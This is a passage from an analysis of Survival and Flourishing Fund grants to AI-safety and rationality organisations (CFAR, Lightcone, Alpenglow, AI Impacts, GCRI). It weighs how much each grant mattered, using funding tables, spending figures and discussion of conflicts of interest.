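The Long-Term Future Fund handled similar ties more openly in the same months. When it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $48,000 for research engineers, it stated in its May 2021 report that Gleave had taken no part in the vote or the final discussion. It attached similar notes to several other grants. These notes don't prove that the decisions were fair, but readers can see from them who stayed out of each one. SFF could have published the same for Critch's grant with very little effort.

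SFF described the $898,000 only as general support, so the grant cannot be matched to particular papers or projects. One project that Critch supervised around that time is known from a $150,000 Long-Term Future Fund grant to Nick Hay, a visiting scholar at the centre. Critch was to advise Hay together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hay planned to build simulated environments in which an AI system has to fit in with an existing group of agents by working out their roles and taking on one of them. Hubinger called it probably the most exciting grant in the July report, because fitting in is a vague goal that a system can learn only from complicated feedback.

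Hay and Krasheninnikov together received 24 per cent of the money in that report, which also announced SFF's $675,000. Some of Tallinn's money may therefore have reached Krueger's and Critch's circles both directly and through the Long-Term Future Fund.

Critch now spends most of his time elsewhere. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he is chief executive and co-founder of HealthcareAgents, a company that campaigns for patients to get early access to health care that uses AI. He still works part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and is the volunteer president of BERI, for which SFF recommended $549,000 in general support in its 2026 round.

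## Organisations whose funding rose or fell: rationality groups, a UK policy institute and research nonprofits

SFF recommended more for CFAR, LessWrong, Alpenglow and AI Impacts in this round than in any earlier one. Its recommendation for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies many kinds of extreme danger, fell by 77 per cent, even though the round was much larger than the one before.

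The table shows each organisation's total grants from all funders, in thousands of dollars, based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements and full list. Figures in brackets are matching pledges.

| Round | CFAR | LessWrong, later Lightcone | Alpenglow | AI Impacts | GCRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (two rounds) | 310 | 260 | – | 100 | 90 |
| First half of 2020 | – | 430 | – | 60 | 140 |
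| Second half of 2020 | 254 | – | – | – | 209 |
| First half of 2021 | 1,207 | 1,055 | 1,013 | 303 | 48 |
| Second half of 2021 | – | 880 | 885 | – | – |
| 2022 (two rounds) | 450 | 1,000 | 908 | 546 | 15 |
| 2023 (two rounds) | – | 2,143 | 829 | 341 | – |
| 2024 main round | – | 514 | 1,083 | – | 53 |
| 2025 main round | – | 661 (+650) | 527 (+38) | – | – |
| 2026 main round | 5 | 3,189 (+493) | 432 (+650) | 351 | – |

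A dash may mean that SFF turned the organisation down or that the organisation did not apply. The Lightcone column excludes $1.92 million that SFF's Initiative Committee, a separate channel for Tallinn's money, recommended in 2024.

Three of the five have spending figures of their own for the period:

| | Spent in 2020 | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges, end of 2021 | This round's grant as a share of 2021 spending |
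|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, later Lightcone | $500,000 | $1,300,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,900,000 | 81% |
| AI Impacts | $280,000 | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 126% |
| GCRI | $300,000 | $415,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 | 12% |

### The Center for Applied Rationality

CFAR became known for its residential workshops. CFAR says about 1,900 people have attended one of its programmes lasting four and a half days or longer. Its grant in this round was almost five times its previous one.

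CFAR was losing another major funder at the time. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had given CFAR $1 million for two years, mainly because it believed the workshops drew talented people into effective altruism. Open Philanthropy called its next grant, for $375,000, an "exit grant" that would provide about one year of operating support. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020) dates the grant to February 2020, so the year ended just before SFF's application deadline.

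CFAR's income from its own programmes had also collapsed, probably because of the pandemic. It fell from $484,000 in 2020 to $26,000 in 2021, according to CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2021. That loss and the expired grant together left a gap of about $833,000, which SFF's $1,207,000 would have covered with $374,000 left over.

Open Philanthropy probably would not have given CFAR this money if SFF had not. Its next listed grant to CFAR, in 2022, was $700,000 for SPARC, a summer programme, rather than for CFAR's general costs. Another donor might have helped, but none is known to have offered.

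The effect of the grants is harder to determine because CFAR and LessWrong shared one charity and one tax return. The charity's contributions rose from $1.62 million in 2020 to $4.36 million in 2021. If Tallinn paid both of this round's grants in full in 2021, they made up 52 per cent of that year's contributions and equalled 82 per cent of the increase.

The charity ended 2021 with a surplus of $833,000 and net assets of $3.25 million. If it had spent the same amount without either grant, its net assets would have fallen from $2.41 million to about $0.98 million, which would not have been enough to survive a second such year.

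CFAR reported spending $810,000 on workshops and $2.41 million on research in 2021. The research figure includes LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum, an office for researchers, and retreats of one to two weeks. SFF's grant to CFAR alone was one and a half times the workshop spending, so at least a third of it must have gone to something else or into savings.

The largest grant of the round went to CFAR at what turned out to be the start of a long lull. CFAR (2025) described itself as active from 2012 to 2020 and then "pretty quiet" until mid-2025. This does not make the grant a mistake, since the recommenders could not know how long the lull would last, and the money may have kept the organisation going until it could become active again. But it is poor evidence that a bigger grant produces more activity.

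SFF recommended another $450,000 for CFAR in late 2022, then nothing in its main rounds until $5,000 in 2026. CFAR reported receiving $150,000 from SFF in the second quarter of 2025. That money is not on SFF's list, perhaps because it came from outside the S-process. CFAR also received $166,000 from a private donor. Its later fundraiser fell short of its goal, but it still scheduled workshops for January and September 2026.

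### LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure

LessWrong's spending in 2021 was 2.6 times its 2020 level, and SFF's grants were large enough to explain the growth. This round's grant was twice what the team spent in 2020. The next round added $880,000, bringing SFF's total for the year to $1,935,000, about $635,000 more than the team spent in 2021.

The team was also widening its work. Oliver Habryka had founded it in 2017 to revive the LessWrong website. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) announced that the site would be one of several projects under a new name, and advertised for software engineers and "generalist entrepreneurs". The announcement is dated 1 October, a few months after SFF planned to pay out this round's grants. Part of the rise in costs came from salaries. Lightcone had decided to pay about 30 per cent below market rates, which was still unusually high for a group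 tied to effective altruism.

If Lightcone had spent the same amount without the $1,055,000, it would have ended 2021 with about $845,000, enough for five months of its 2022 plan instead of eleven. It would probably have hired more slowly or looked for other donors.

Lightcone had a better chance than CFAR of finding donors outside SFF. In the second half of 2021, the Casey and Family Foundation, a new funder in SFF's process, supplied $500,000 of the $880,000 for Lightcone. That fits Mowshowitz's view that there was more money than good places to put it. But the foundation was using SFF's recommenders, so its grant doesn't show that a donor outside SFF would have funded Lightcone.

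Lightcone soon grew larger than its host, CFAR. ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* shows that the charity's spending rose to $10.2 million in 2022, then fell to $9.4 million in 2023. In 2023 CFAR paid eight "team leads", including Habryka, between $151,000 and $340,000 each, and paid its president, Anna Salamon, $23,000. Judging by those salaries, Lightcone seems to have accounted for most of the growth.

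Some of the new spending went on buildings. Lightcone Infrastructure ran shared offices in 2022 and early 2023, then began turning the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, into a campus. It described this work in a public appeal for money in June 2023, so two years of large grants had not made it financially secure. Lightcone also said in the appeal that it had written the app that runs the S-process, which means SFF came to depend on one of its regular grant recipients for software.

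In 2026 SFF recommended a total of $3.68 million for Lightcone. Most of it, $3.01 million, was to come from Moskovitz rather than Tallinn, who was to give $178,000 outright and up to $493,000 in matching money. In 2021 LessWrong's grant had been slightly smaller than CFAR's, but in 2026 Lightcone's was more than 700 times as large as CFAR's.

### Alpenglow

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded Alpenglow in London to put researchers who study extreme risks in touch with the British government. It was later renamed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and SFF's list gives both names for a grant in late 2023.

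SFF had recommended nothing for Alpenglow before 2021, but then recommended $1,013,000, $885,000 and $908,000 in three consecutive rounds, a total of $2.81 million. This regular support may have mattered more than the size of any one grant, because an institute that expects more funding can offer longer contracts.

Alpenglow's staff contributed to *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. The report called for a government chief risk officer and for keeping AI away from the control of nuclear weapons. Much of this work was probably done before SFF's money arrived. By December 2021 Alpenglow had also recruited Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Her move was a loss to the centre, which SFF also funded in this round.

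No figures are available for Alpenglow's income or staff before and after the grant, so it is impossible to say what share of its budget came from SFF or how much it grew as a result.

Later rounds offer a little evidence about other donors. In late 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other large-scale risks, supplied $769,000 of the policy institute's $829,000, and Tallinn gave $60,000. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth at least $25 million, so it might have been able to help then too. But it became a funder in SFF's process only later, and there is no evidence that it was considering Alpenglow in 2021.

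The 2026 recommendation, at $1,082,000, is close in size to the first one, but 60 per cent of it is a matching pledge, whereas SFF's 2021 grants were unconditional. Moskovitz's part is $3,000. If the institute cannot persuade other donors to give, it will get $432,000, less than half of what SFF recommended in 2021.

### AI Impacts

Of the three groups with their own spending figures, AI Impacts depended most on this round. Its $303,000 was three times what SFF had recommended for it in late 2019 and more than it spent in either 2020 or 2021.

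AI Impacts' spending fell by 14 per cent in 2021, even though it received a grant that year. For most of the year it had only one or two people, who continued its studies of how long AI systems take to go from beginner to superhuman level at tasks such as chess and image recognition. The grant seems to have mainly funded the following year, when the group planned to hire again and spend $650,000, about twice its previous peak of $316,000 in 2019.

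AI Impacts ended 2021 with about $340,000 in cash and pledges. If that included the whole grant, the group would have had about $37,000 without it, enough for three weeks at the planned rate of spending. It would have had to drop the expansion or find another donor quickly.

It could also ask Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had both supported it before, and its budget was small enough for a single large donor to cover. McCaleb gave $82,000, so Tallinn was not the only person willing to fund it, although both men relied on the same recommenders.

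SFF recommended nothing for AI Impacts in the next two rounds, then $546,000 in late 2022. A group with a budget this size can struggle to hire when its main grants arrive so irregularly. In 2026 SFF recommended $351,000, with $239,000 from Moskovitz and $112,000 from Tallinn. That is only 16 per cent more than in 2021, although the round was far larger.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

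GCRI's spending rose by 38 per cent in 2021, although the funding SFF recommended for it fell from $349,000 to $48,000. The 2020 recommendations, made over two rounds, had exceeded the $300,000 GCRI spent that year. In 2021 GCRI hired a research associate, Andrea Owe, and it ended the year with enough money for about 20 months of planned spending.

GCRI spent $715,000 in 2020 and 2021 combined and had about $600,000 left, so it had at least $1,315,000 to draw on over the two years. SFF's recommendations from 2019 to the end of 2021 total $487,000. Even if Tallinn, McCaleb and SFF paid all of that, at least $828,000 must have come from other donors or older savings.

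SFF did not explain the cut. The recommenders may have thought that GCRI already had enough money and that another dollar would do more good at AI Impacts. GCRI may also have asked for less, or it may have lost its strongest supporter when the panel changed after the previous round. The last possibility can't be checked because Habryka is the only person named on both panels.

The cut may have hurt GCRI later. It planned to spend 16 per cent less in 2022, and one of its researchers, Robert de Neufville, left in December 2021. But GCRI had $600,000 available, so it was not forced to shrink in 2022, and de Neufville may have left for reasons unrelated to money. SFF has recommended only $68,000 for GCRI since this round, and nothing in 2025 or 2026.
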